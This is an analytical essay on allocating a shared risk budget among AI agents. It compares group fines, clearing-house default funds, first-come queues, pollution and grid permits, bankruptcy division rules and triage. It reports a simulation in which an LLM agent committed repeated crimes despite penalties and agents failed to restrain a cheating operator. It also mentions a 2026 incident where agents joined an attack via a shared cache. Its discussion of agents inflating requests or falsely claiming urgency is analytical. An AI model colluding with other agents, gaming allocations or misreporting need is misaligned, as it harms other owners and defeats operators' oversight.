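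Two features of the experiment made it a hard test for group fines. First, a fine of 7 tokens with a one-in-three chance of a check costs about 2.3 tokens on average, while contributing the required 11 tokens costs a participant 5.5 after the project's payout, so a selfish player would have risked the fine under either regime. Second, the computer's checks were free and accurate, so the authority did not need to draw on members' knowledge of each other, which Levinson claimed was the main advantage of group sanctions. The result therefore counts most heavily against group penalties where the enforcer can already see who did what, as the operator of a budget with a reliable ledger usually can.

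Chapkovski describes two experiments with different results. In one, by Dickson, one member of each group of five acted as the authority and could punish the others collectively. Cooperation rose slightly and briefly when the authority gained from the group's success, and fell when the authority's interests were opposed to the group's. In the other, by Fatas and colleagues, if a group's average contribution was too low, one randomly chosen member was excluded from the proceeds. This closely resembles a system that blocks whichever agent comes last. Participants thought the procedure unfair, yet it raised cooperation significantly. However, the chance of exclusion grew with the number of violators, so each participant had a direct reason to contribute.

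### Agreeing in advance to share losses

Members of a clearing house accept a group burden without having to police each other. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pays if either fails to. Each member must deposit money, called margin, to cover likely losses on its own positions. Members also contribute to a default fund, which pays when a member's losses exceed its margin.

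Nasdaq Clearing, which served the Nordic electricity market, had to use its fund in September 2018. According to *Deconstructing default*, a report by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, the gap between Nordic and German power prices widened on 10 September by 17 times the average move in earlier sessions. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded for himself, had bet that the gap would narrow and could not meet a demand for more margin. Nasdaq declared him in default the next day and auctioned his positions.

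Aas's own deposits covered the first losses. Of the remaining €114 million, Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million from its own capital. The other €107 million, or 94%, came from the default fund and used up about two-thirds of it. The notices to refill the fund went out on Thursday, 13 September, according to Nasdaq's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that members had until the following Monday to pay or face default themselves. They paid in time. In *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018), Nasdaq promised them a proportional share of any money recovered from Aas.

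The other members had done nothing wrong, but they had joined under rules that set this order of payment, and they had benefited from those rules. Clarus' *Default at Nasdaq Clearing*, an analysis by a financial technology firm, notes that most members would not want margins high enough to make the fund unnecessary, because clearing would then cost everyone more. Each member saves a little every day and accepts a small risk of a large bill. An owner who joins a shared safety budget can make a similar bargain, getting more headroom than a fixed allowance would provide but risking an occasional refusal.

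That bargain gives members a good reason to accept losses when another member fails, but not when the clearing house makes a mistake. Nasdaq invited only four of the market's 166 members to bid in its closed auction, because it wanted to avoid extreme price movements while it sold the positions. *Hammer horror*, an article on the aftermath, reports that members strongly suspected this first auction had failed through mismanagement and had caused the €107 million loss they had to cover. If they were right, they paid for the clearing house's error under a rule meant for a trader's default. Nasdaq had only €7 million of its own money at stake, so it had much less to lose from a bad auction than its members did. An operator that sets the charges for a shared safety budget could put owners in the same position if it loses nothing from its own errors.

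The members' burden also had little to do with Levinson's reason for group sanctions. *Nasdaq Clearing AB* (2018), a notice from Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, explains that the clearing house sets the margin for each member's positions. The other members had no such control over Aas. The fund worked as insurance, and its burden was acceptable because of consent and a fixed order of payment.

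After the default, Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power* reported that Nasdaq would demand larger deposits to shift some risk from the common fund back to the owners of the positions. A manager at the Finnish power company Fortum warned that this could reduce trading. *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default*, by the finance professor Varma, recommends separate funds for separate markets, so that a failure in one doesn't reach members of another. Owners whose agents do very different work could likewise ask for separate budgets, though each smaller budget would leave less room for bursts of activity.

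### Would AI agents police each other?

For a group to police itself, its agents must notice misconduct, act on it and respond when others act against them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested these abilities in a simulated town of ten agents, all running the same Grok model from xAI. The agents could work, talk and vote, and they could commit four crimes, which were punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought a penalty for the offender alone. The experiment therefore tested the abilities that group punishment depends on, but not group punishment itself.

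In ten runs of two simulated days each, the agents committed 272 crimes. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of them and kept committing crimes despite receiving 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

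The penalties may have been too small. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report lost the offender 210. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the expected penalty was 69 points even when every genuine report could be proven. An agent that calculated perfectly would have kept offending, much like a selfish participant in Chapkovski's experiment. These penalties did not deter Anchor, an agent instructed to seek conflict, but this is little evidence of what a much larger penalty would do.

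The other nine agents, by contrast, committed 28 crimes in the five runs where proof depended on witnesses and 11 in the five where a signed record could prove any crime. In the runs with signed records, the agents had also read in their instructions that every reported crime would be proven, so either the proof or the announcement could explain the drop.

The agents policed each other poorly. About two-thirds of the crimes went unreported, and offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. In a further study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let the one that ran the platform cheat. It allowed its own agents' crimes, deleted them from the log, and penalised innocent agents on false reports. Agents filed 42 complaints, and none succeeded. They could have proposed removing an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation, but none did.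 The agents had only two simulated days, a short time for a reputation to form or a vote to build support, and they all ran on one model. Two of the researchers also designed the shared record that came out best in the study.

Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review had more mixed results. Simulated agents committed fewer crimes when they believed punishment was more severe, and costly punishment helped agents built on one model to keep cooperating. But in public goods games, reasoning models often avoided joining an institution that could punish them and lived off the contributions of others. In a real security incident in 2026, agents from OpenAI made contact through a shared software cache, and most of those active there joined an attack, so an operator could not have relied on them to restrain each other.

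### Pressure on owners

An owner can respond to a penalty in ways that its agent may not. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a penalty may not change an agent's behaviour if the agent's instructions stay the same. The owner writes those instructions and can change them, choose another model or switch the agent off. The owner also pays the bill and will still be around in the next budget period. If Anchor had worked for a company that lost money with each penalty, the company would have had good reason to change Anchor's instructions long before the fifty-fourth penalty.

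Levinson's argument applies best to AI when the agents share an owner. The owner and the agents form a group in which the owner can observe, instruct and remove every other member. If one agent wastes spare capacity, the operator can reduce the allowance for all the owner's agents without finding out which one was at fault. The owner can usually find that out more easily than the operator can.

Pressure of this kind fails if the owner can't be found or has nothing to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The owner must answer the claim or risk losing the ship. The paper proposes that courts could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. This would put pressure on an owner through its property. Seizure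 can also stop an agent that has no owner, although nobody would then learn from the penalty.

A new agent poses a related problem, because it has no record and the other owners may not know who owns it. One solution is for it to inherit the reputation of whoever made it or vouches for it. If the new agent misuses the budget, its sponsor's other agents lose standing and may be allowed to use less of it. This gives the sponsor a reason to test an agent before introducing it, and gives the other owners some assurance without having to exclude every outside agent.

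How fair this is depends on how far the inheritance extends. An owner controls its own agents, so it can reasonably lose headroom when one of them misbehaves. A model's developer has some control, since it trains the model and can withdraw access, but it doesn't choose the tasks that customers set. The developer's other customers have no control over the misbehaving agent. If C and D run on the same model for different owners, cutting D's headroom because of C's conduct would punish a company that could neither see the problem nor fix it. D's owner could switch to another model, and the developer would lose business if enough customers did the same, but D's owner would already have been penalized.

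## The case for first come, first served

An operator can avoid judging any agent's record, model or owner by granting requests in order of arrival until the budget runs out. A shared safety budget works this way unless someone programs another rule. The admission check that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe depends only on whether the new charge fits within the remaining budget, not on which agent needs that budget most or which may ask for it later.

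Suppose the system either grants a request in full or refuses it, and agents A, B, C and D ask for 10, 30, 60 and 100 units of a 100-unit budget. If D comes first, it takes the whole budget and the others get nothing. In any other order, D gets nothing, because even A's 10 units leave too little for it, and A, B and C all get what they asked for, because their requests total 100 units. D comes first in six of the 24 possible orders, so if all orders are equally likely, D has a one in four chance of acting and each of the others has a three in four chance.

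The rule's main advantage is that the operator needs to know very little. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, point out that most other methods, including a lottery, require the distributor to identify all the candidates first. A hospital with one free intensive-care bed can't leave it empty to see who else falls ill that week. The operator of a budget faces a similar problem at nine in the morning, when A asks for 10 units and nobody knows whether D will ask for any. If the operator refuses A to save room for D and D never asks, A has lost its action with no benefit to D.

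Arrival order avoids that waste because it grants every request that fits. Some headroom can still go unused if the next request is too large. For example, if only A and D ask, in that order, 90 units go unused because D wants 100.

The rule also leaves little room for favouritism. John and Millum give the example of a dermatologist who books a golfing friend for the next day, ahead of patients who called earlier. A strict queue prevents this. American law adopted the principle early. *Queues in Law* (Perry and Zarsky, 2013) notes that the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required telegraph operators to send messages "in the order of their reception", with an exception for government dispatches. Such impartiality is especially valuable if the operator runs its own agents on the shared budget. An owner who is refused can check the decision against a log of arrival times, without anyone having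 to argue about need, provided that the operator can't alter the log.

Finally, arrival order protects agents that have relied on an early grant. An agent that has reserved headroom may then negotiate with a supplier and book transport, and the reservation would be of little use if a later request could displace it. John and Millum argue that a distributor who sets up a queue makes a commitment to the people who join it. Those people also owe it to each other not to jump ahead, because each benefits from the others' restraint. This is a good reason to honour grants already made, but it doesn't justify allocating tomorrow's budget by arrival order.

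### Does arriving first give an agent a stronger claim?

John and Millum deny that being early gives anyone a stronger claim in itself. The closest thing to such a claim comes from John Locke's theory of property, which lets people acquire something unowned by working on it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nobody can meet that condition with a scarce good, and D leaves nothing for others when it takes all 100 units. John and Millum also imagine a government that promises to announce by the end of the week how it will distribute a scarce flu drug. People who start queuing on Monday don't oblige the government to serve them first.

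They think arrival order is fair when the distributor has no reason to expect one candidate to be earlier than another. Their example is tea served outside a meeting room, where nobody knows in advance who will sit near the door. Haustein and Jox (2024), in *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care*, criticised the rule's use in a psychiatric day hospital, even though the eligible patients had roughly equal claims. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, describe their alternative as "last come, first served". That would be hard to apply to a daily budget, because the operator wouldn't know which agent was last until the day was over.

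AI agents seldom have an equal chance of being early. Fernandez writes that when nobody has chosen an allocation rule, timing, retry rate and latency (the delay on a connection) cause lasting differences in what agents receive. The hour when the budget renews is one such cause. In winter, midnight in London is 9 a.m. in Tokyo and 7 p.m. in New York, so a budget that renews then lets Japanese companies claim each day's headroom first, at the start of their working day.

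How often an agent retries can matter even more. Suppose a cancelled reservation frees 60 units at a random moment, and two agents each want all of them. One retries every second and the other every minute. The first agent will get the units about 119 times out of 120, even though it may not need them more.

These advantages also recur, because an agent with a slow connection is late every day, while someone who sits far from the door today may sit near it tomorrow. John and Millum make a similar point about serving people in alphabetical order, which may be fair once but favours the same people if repeated.

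Perry and Zarsky offer a reason to give arrival time some weight anyway. Arriving early often takes effort, and effort can show how much somebody wants the good, as when football fans camp outside a ticket office. This reasoning works poorly for software agents, which can send a thousand extra requests with almost no effort. An agent's arrival time then depends more on its owner's engineering than on the value of the task. The rule also rewards agents for requesting headroom before they need it, and there is separate evidence of this incentive.

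### Pollution permits in order of application

US air-quality law has rationed a shared limit in this way for decades. In areas with relatively clean air, the Clean Air Act allows the concentration of certain pollutants to rise above a baseline only by a set amount, called the *increment*. A company that wants to build a large new plant must show that its emissions will not push the area past the increment. Each permit leaves less for the next applicant, who may have to give up a project that would have been lawful a year earlier.

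Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, explains that the Act does not specify how to divide an increment among applicants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose first come, first served in 1978, but conceded that it "may not be adequate on a long-term basis" and urged the states to develop alternatives. Stensvaag found that this default was still in use almost everywhere.

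Early applicants sometimes received nearly the whole increment. In one 1981 decision, regulators accepted a predicted rise in sulphur dioxide of 87.3 micrograms per cubic metre against an increment of 91, which left 4% for everyone else. States may allow each applicant less. New York barred any project from taking more than 25% of the available annual increment, or 75% of the short-term one, without clearance from a senior office. For disputes between states, the EPA replaced arrival order with a rule that neither state could approve plants that would use more than half of the increment at their border.

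Polluters keep their permits for years, so an early application can shut out later companies for a long time. When a budget resets daily, the agent that arrives first gains an advantage for only that day. First come, first served is therefore easier to defend for agents than for polluters, as long as the same agents don't arrive first every day.

### The queue for the power grid

In the United States, anyone who wants to connect a power plant to the transmission grid has to apply and wait for engineers to study the effects. Grid operators traditionally studied projects one at a time, in order of application. Applying was cheap, and the queues grew by 20% to 40% a year between 2019 and 2023, according to Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks them. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and Gorman, 2024) counted 11,597 active projects at the end of 2023, with a combined capacity of about 2,598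 gigawatts (GW).

Developers could hold a place in the queue with little money at stake, and speculative projects delayed the studies that real ones needed (Clean Power Press, 2025). By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was operating, according to figures that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in July 2026 and the American Public Power Association reported.

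In July 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 2023, which moved the system toward "first ready, first served". Grid operators now study projects in clusters, and developers must show they are ready, pay deposits and face penalties for withdrawing. California's queue halved from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to an August analysis by S&P Global (2026), while the queues in Texas and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, grew. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) counted 1,919 GW still in queues nationwide at the end of June 2026. The median time from application to operation had fallen from 5.5 years to 4.8.

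The reform is only partly responsible for the improvement. A September analysis by S&P Global (2026) attributes part of the decline in renewable projects to the end of tax credits, and Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge the order's full effect. Developers still withdraw more than 40% of capacity after signing a connection agreement, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that a plant will be built.

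Britain moved further away from first come, first served. Its grid connection queue had grown tenfold in five years, according to NESO, the National Energy System Operator, and exceeded 700 GW, about four times what the country needs by 2030. NESO's *Connections Reform Results* reports that some ready-to-build projects had waited up to ten years. Under the new rules, a project receives a confirmed date and a place in the queue only if it is both ready, which includes having land rights, and needed under the government's energy plans. Other projects may try again in a later application window.

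In December 2025, NESO announced that 283 GW of generation and storage would receive offers to connect by 2035. Energy-Storage.news (2025) reported that the reform cut 153 GW of battery projects from the queue. National Grid's *Connections Reform Phase 1* (2026) reported that 298 offers, about 92% of those in the first phase, had been issued to NESO by August 2026.

Replacing arrival order required many difficult judgements. In February 2026, National Grid told customers that NESO was reworking its planning assumptions, so engineers would have to repeat studies from the year before. That month the energy regulator, Ofgem, reported that 210 of 340 projects with a protected connection date would get a different date or connection point, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (2026), a newsletter from the company GridteamAI. In September, *UK grid connections reform mishandled,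 regulator finds* (2026) reported that the regulator had assessed NESO and found that the reform had failed on multiple counts.

Early arrivals also kept some of their advantage. NESO protected certain battery projects because their developers had already invested time and money in them. These projects alone exceed the planned battery capacity for 2035 by 62 GW, and new ones are unlikely to be able to connect before then, according to the trade publication PV Tech. Developers who applied under the old rules therefore block a newcomer with a better battery project. The longer an operator allocates by order of arrival, the more promises it will have to break or honour when it changes the rule.

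An agent budget should be easier to reform, because most reservations last minutes and nobody has bought land based on them. Readiness is also easier to check for a purchase than for a power station. For example, the system could reserve headroom only after the agent has a supplier's quote and its owner's approval. But requests are even easier for an agent to make than they were for a power developer, so a ledger that lets agents reserve freely could fill with speculative requests much faster.

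### Keeping the queue but repairing it

An operator can keep arrival order and make unused reservations expire. As headroom runs low, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system cancels reservations that agents have held for too long. This defends against hoarding, including by an attacker who reserves headroom only to stop others from acting. Expiry works badly if the same agent can reserve again a moment later, so the operator might impose a waiting period. The system must also block the expired action. Otherwise the agent could complete it after another agent had received the same headroom, and the total would exceed the budget.

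A deposit discourages speculative reservations from the start. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of needing headroom for a purchase worth $2,000 to its owner. A free reservation is worth $200 on average. If the owner forfeits a $500 deposit whenever the agent doesn't go ahead, the reservation loses $250 on average, and it is worthwhile only if the chance of using it exceeds 20%. Britain may add something similar. According to National Grid, Ofgem has consulted on a commitment fee and further milestones for projects in the queue.

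Deposits are meant to prevent waste, but they can also encourage an agent to take a risk it has good reason to avoid. This matters more for a safety budget than for a power grid. If the agent discovers at the last moment that the purchase would lose $300, but cancelling costs $500, completing the purchase is cheaper. The operator can reduce this problem by refunding most of the deposit when an agent cancels promptly, or by charging agents for the time they hold the headroom, which is close to pricing it.

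Use-it-or-lose-it rules return what a holder leaves unused. Air-quality regulators make unused capacity available to others, but they don't take it away from the holder. Stensvaag gives an EPA example in which a plant may emit 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but has recently emitted only 300. When another company applies, officials can count only those 300 tons against the increment. Because the first plant's permit still allows 600, both plants can later emit their full amounts and together exceed the limit. The operator of a shared budget therefore has to cancel the unused part of a grant before giving it to anyone else. Standing allowances create a further problem, because an owner who fears losing next month's allowance may take risks this month just to keep it.

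The operator could also let refused agents keep their place in line. Under the basic ledger, having asked yesterday doesn't help D today, so D can be refused for the same reason every day. If the operator served refused requests first when the budget renewed, D would get its 100 units the next morning. John and Millum show that serving people in order spreads waiting time more evenly than other methods that waste nothing. But a place in tomorrow's line is useless to an agent responding to a price that will have changed by then. If the four agents repeated their requests every day, the line would also grow by 100 units a day, and the budget would soon have a backlog like the grid's.

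A lottery most directly addresses the advantage of speed. The operator could collect requests for a minute and serve them in random order, so that a connection a few milliseconds faster would almost never matter. Each owner should have one entry per draw, or owners could improve their chances by sending more requests or running more agents. John and Millum discuss a version that draws lots only when requests compete, and note that it is still first come, first served between one batch and the next. Urgent requests would also have to wait for the draw.

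Even a random order doesn't give the four agents equal chances of acting. D has one chance in four and A has three in four, because A's smaller request is more likely to fit in what the others leave. Although the lottery doesn't reward speed, it still rewards small requests, so D's owner has a reason to split its request.

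## The case for proportional, equal or priority shares

If agents can carry out part of what they asked to do, the operator can collect requests for a short period, add them up and trim them to fit the budget, instead of granting or refusing each one whole. It then has to decide how much to trim from each agent's requests.

Economists call this a claims problem. The parties' claims add up to more than there is to divide, as when a bankrupt debtor cannot pay every creditor. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) traces the formal study of such problems to O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980), which appeared in a journal in 1982.

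Let E be the budget, cᵢ the request of agent i, and C the sum of all requests. A rule gives each agent a grant xᵢ that is neither negative nor larger than its request, and the grants add up to E. The main rules are:

- Proportional: xᵢ = cᵢ × E / C.
- Equal awards: xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ), where λ is the number that makes the grants add up to E.
- Equal losses: xᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − λ), with λ set in the same way.
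- Priority: xᵢ = min(cᵢ, whatever is left after every agent ranked above i).

In the running example E is 100 and C is 200, and λ happens to be 30 under both equal awards and equal losses.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Proportional | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Priority, in the order A, C, B, D | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

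The total risk is 100 units in every case. C receives 30 units under three of the rules, but D's grant ranges from 0 to 70.

### What each rule treats as fair

The proportional rule applies Broome's formula, using the size of each request as the size of the claim. The budget covers half of what the agents want, so each gets half. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) calls it the rule most used in practice. It suits creditors well because their claims record money they lent, whereas an agent's request records only what the agent asked for. A's owner could fairly object that A gets only 5 units because others asked for a lot, even though the budget is ten times what A needs.

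Equal awards raises every agent's grant at the same rate until the agent has what it requested or the budget runs out. When all four have 10 units, A has its full request and gets no more. The remaining 60 units bring B, C and D to 30 each. Giving any of them more would mean taking from an agent that has no more than it does. D's owner will dislike this rule, especially if D serves a thousand customers and B serves one. The operator could give agents different weights, but would then have to justify them.

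Under equal losses, the operator starts with everyone's full request and takes the same amount from each, so that everyone makes the same sacrifice. A's share reaches zero after a cut of 10 units, and B's after 30. The rule appeals most to owners with large requests. The owners of A and B would reject it, since their agents could not act at all.

Another reason to be wary of equal losses for a safety budget is that an owner can make an agent safer and get less done as a result. Suppose C's owner finds a safer way to do the same task, so that C needs 30 units instead of 60. Before the change, all three sharing rules let C do half of its task. Afterwards, equal awards gives C the full 30 units, the proportional rule gives it 17.6, or 59% of the task, and equal losses gives it 10, or a third.

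The Talmud contains a compromise between the two equal rules. In one case, two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. In another case, a man dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* recounts that they receive 50, 100 and 150 from an estate of 300, which looks proportional. But they split an estate of 100 equally, and they receive 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200.

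These figures puzzled scholars for well over a thousand years, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that every pair of creditors divides its combined share the way the two people divide the garment. When the estate is at most half of total claims, the resulting rule applies equal awards to half of each claim. When the estate is larger, everyone first receives half of their claim, and the rest is divided by equal losses.

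The agents' budget is exactly half of their total requests, so the Talmud rule gives 5, 15, 30 and 50, the same as the proportional rule. With a budget of 60, however, the proportional rule gives 3, 9, 18 and 30, while the Talmud rule gives 5, 15, 20 and 20. The Talmud rule therefore protects small requests when there is very little headroom.

Experiments do not consistently favour one rule. In studies that Thomson reviews, Gächter and Riedl found more support for proportional division when claims were similar in size, and relatively more for equal awards as claims grew further apart. Bosmans and Schokkaert asked people about a failed firm repaying investors and a pension fund that couldn't keep its promises. People leaned toward proportional shares for the investors and equality for the pensioners. These results give the proportional rule less support here than its popularity in bankruptcy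 would suggest, because the four requests for headroom differ by a factor of ten and are not investments.

### Asking for more than the agent needs

All of these formulas rely on the amounts agents request. An agent can't lower the charge for an action, but it can ask for more actions than it needs. Suppose C needs 60 units and requests 120. Under the proportional rule, its grant rises from 30 to 46.2. The increase comes out of the honest agents' grants, which fall to 3.8 for A, 11.5 for B and 38.5 for D. Capping each request at the size of the budget helps only a little, since C can still request 100 and get 41.7. Equal losses is worse, because requesting 120 doubles C's grant from 30 to 60. Under equal awards, C gets 30 however much it inflates its request.

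*Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) models a supplier that cannot fill all of its retailers' orders and doesn't know how much each retailer really wants. Under a broad class of rules, including proportional division, retailers order more than they want so that they get a larger share. Other rules lead retailers to order exactly what they want, but none of those rules maximizes the retailers' total profit.

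Cachon and Lariviere also found that a rule open to exaggeration may lead the supplier to build more capacity, which can leave even the retailers better off. This benefit doesn't apply to a shared safety budget, where more capacity means a higher cap on harm. An operator who mistook inflated requests for real demand might raise the cap for no good reason.

When every agent exaggerates, the proportional rule can stop dividing units in proportion to need. Suppose the operator caps requests at 100 units and no agent wants more than it needs. In one stable outcome, A requests 33.3 units and the others request 100 each, so the grants are 10, 30, 30 and 30. A and B get exactly what they need, and C and D can't request any more. This is the equal-awards division, but the operator has learned almost nothing about what the agents need.

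The operator could reach the same division with honest requests by adopting equal awards from the start, because no agent would gain from a false request. An agent that requests less than λ already gets what it wants. An agent that requests more than λ gets λ, and raising its request doesn't change that, because λ depends only on the budget and the requests below it. Asking for less than λ would leave it further from what it needs.

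Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, showed that this property is rare. He called equal awards the uniform rule, and his version also covers cases where there is more to divide than the agents want. *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, by Massó and Neme, summarises his result as showing that the uniform rule is the only one that is efficient, treats agents alike regardless of their names, and never rewards a false request. A fixed priority order also gives agents no reason to lie about how much they want, but it does not treat them alike. A second survey by Thomson (2014), on this kind of division problem, finds that the uniform rule is the best behaved from a variety of viewpoints.

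The result depends on agents having single-peaked preferences, meaning that each agent has one best amount and is worse off the further its grant is from that amount, in either direction. Massó and Neme worked out how far this assumption can be relaxed while some rule still has closely similar properties. It can't be dropped entirely, because if A could use, store or sell extra headroom, it would request 100 instead of 10, and equal awards would give every agent 25.

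The assumption also leaves out rivalry, because under it each agent cares only about its own grant. If A's owner competes with D's, it may request 25 units that A doesn't need, just to cut D's grant from 30 to 25. The result also doesn't cover an owner that splits its request among several agents. O'Neill showed that an owner gains nothing by doing this under the proportional rule, but it can gain under equal awards.

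The choice of rule may hardly matter if agents want as much headroom as they can get. Zumer and colleagues describe a 2012 result by Ashlagi and colleagues in which claimants can freely claim anything up to a common limit. If the rule hands out everything, treats equal claims equally and never gives a smaller claim more than a larger one, everyone ends up with an equal share, or with the limit if that is lower, regardless of their needs.

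Zumer and colleagues therefore make claims costly. In their model, a claimant pays one rate for each true unit claimed, which covers evidence and lawyers, and an equal or higher rate for each false unit, which also covers penalties. The rate for false units must be at least the most a claimant could gain from an extra unit. The rate for true units must be no more than the least a claimant could gain from an extra unit, or honest claimants will ask for too little.

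The proportional rule and equal awards do badly by this test. They induce honesty only if honest proof is free and each false unit costs at least as much as a unit of the estate is worth. The rule that best withstands costly proof, a relative of the Talmud rule, works for four claimants as long as honest proof costs at most a quarter of the claimed value and a false claim costs at least three quarters of it. It gives A, B, C and D 2.5, 7.5, 25 and 65, which is close to equal losses and leaves the small agents with very little.

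The two theories recommend different rules because they make different assumptions about whether an agent wants headroom it doesn't need. Sprumont's assumption that it doesn't is plausible if unused headroom expires at the end of the day, owners can't resell it, and the owners aren't rivals. If any of these conditions fails, the equal awards rule loses much of its protection against inflated requests, and the operator has to check them.

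### Actions that cannot be split

Sharing also assumes that a partial grant is useful. If each of the four requests is for a single action, proportional division gives every agent half of what it needs, so none can act. None can act under equal losses either. Equal awards lets A and B act but leaves C and D with 30 units each that they can't use. The priority order A, C, B, D lets A, B and C act and uses the whole budget.

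There is also a theoretical argument for priority. Moulin (2000), in *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods*, asked which rules give stable results when circumstances change. One requirement, consistency, is that if some agents leave with their grants, reapplying the rule to the remaining agents and budget should not change anyone's share. The other requirements are that if the budget shrinks or grows after the operator has announced the grants, adjusting them should give the same result as recalculating them from scratch.

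According to Moulin's *Priority Rules and Other Inequitable Rationing Methods*, an earlier version of the paper, only priority rules meet all three requirements when the good comes in whole units. The purchasing company is rationing whole units, since it has room for thirty-two identical orders. If it wants stable answers and whole orders, it needs to rank its agents.

A ranking treats some agents better than others, which is justified only if the order reflects something that matters. The mathematics doesn't determine the order, and an operator that has no reason to prefer one can use chance instead. Moulin later showed, as Thomson reports, that if a rule may assign probabilities instead of fixed amounts, proportional chances are the only way to meet the two requirements about a changing budget while treating equal claims equally.

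### Priority by need and urgency

The best-known reason for a ranking comes from medicine. In an emergency department, a nurse sorts patients by how soon they need treatment, often into five levels. Someone with a suspected heart attack goes ahead of someone with a sprained ankle who arrived two hours earlier. Few people think this wrongs the patient with the ankle, because a longer wait is much less serious than a risk of death. In a disaster, rescuers also consider how much treatment would help, and they may pass over someone they can't save.

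Some agents' tasks are more urgent than others. One agent may be trying to stop a fraudulent payment that will clear in ten minutes, while another is placing an order that could wait until Thursday. If the second agent has used up the headroom, arrival order and proportional shares both let the fraud go through. The case for priority is even stronger when the blocked action would reduce danger. Closing a security hole may use up headroom because the change could break something, but leaving it open may be riskier for everyone. Google's release freeze exempts security fixes for much the same reason.

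Experiments with simulated robots show that success can depend heavily on whether shares match need. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) tested route planning for teams of five or ten robots that shared one limit on total risk. A route close to an obstacle was shorter but used more of the limit. When the planner gave each robot an equal, fixed share, no team succeeded at any limit tested.

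One alternative was to move risk allowance to the robots that needed it. When a robot could find no route within its share, the planner calculated the minimum risk that robot needed and took the difference from robots with some to spare. This method succeeded in about three quarters of cases at the tightest budgets and almost always at slightly looser ones. It made little difference whether the initial shares were equal or weighted, as long as the planner could move them later.

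The comparison puts equal shares at an unusual disadvantage, because a plan counted only if every robot had a route, so one robot with too small a risk allowance was enough to make the whole team fail. The planner also calculated each robot's needs, and no robot had an owner who would gain by overstating them. The result is good evidence for shifting headroom to the agents that need it within a single company, but between companies someone first has to find out what each agent needs.

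Medical writers disagree about what need should mean even when the facts are clear. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions*, criticised treating the sickest first because it ignores how much each patient would benefit. They also argued that the principle tacitly assumes the shortage is temporary, so that less ill patients can be treated later. That assumption may hold when a price alert overloads an agent budget for a day, but it fails if requests are twice the budget every day, because the agents that wait today will face the same shortage tomorrow.

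A nurse compares patients on one scale, the danger to their health, but the operator of a budget shared by AI agents may have to compare a hospital's drug order with a retailer's sale and a bank's payment. Broad categories, such as preventing injury before preventing financial loss, would settle the clear cases but leave most commercial requests in the same class. The operator would still need another rule within that class, and could use equal awards or use prices to find out who values the headroom most.

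### When every task is urgent

If urgent tasks get more headroom, owners have a reason to call every task urgent. If all four agents in the example mark their requests urgent, the operator can't use the label to rank them and must divide the headroom by whatever rule breaks ties. If one owner labels honestly while the rest don't, that owner does worse, because only its routine requests are marked as routine.

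Doctors have responded to this incentive too, although they were acting for patients. Until March 2002, American rules gave patients waiting for a liver higher priority if they were in intensive care. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found that these patients' use of intensive care fell sharply once it no longer affected priority, especially where several transplant centres competed. The centres had apparently been admitting some patients to intensive care to move them up the list.

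The reformed system relied on a score from laboratory tests, which are harder to manipulate than a decision to admit someone. But in a scandal that became public in Germany in 2012, hospital staff had raised patients' scores by falsely reporting that the patients were on dialysis. An operator can likewise prefer evidence from outside the agent, such as a payment's clearing time or an alarm from a machine, to the agent's own description. This won't work for every kind of urgency, because often only the owner knows how much harm a day's delay would do.

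Audits can help deter false claims of urgency. Suppose a false claim is worth $2,000 to an owner, who keeps the gain even if caught. If the operator audits one claim in twenty and always recognises a false one, the penalty must exceed $40,000 to make lying unprofitable. If the operator audits one in four, a penalty above $8,000 is enough.

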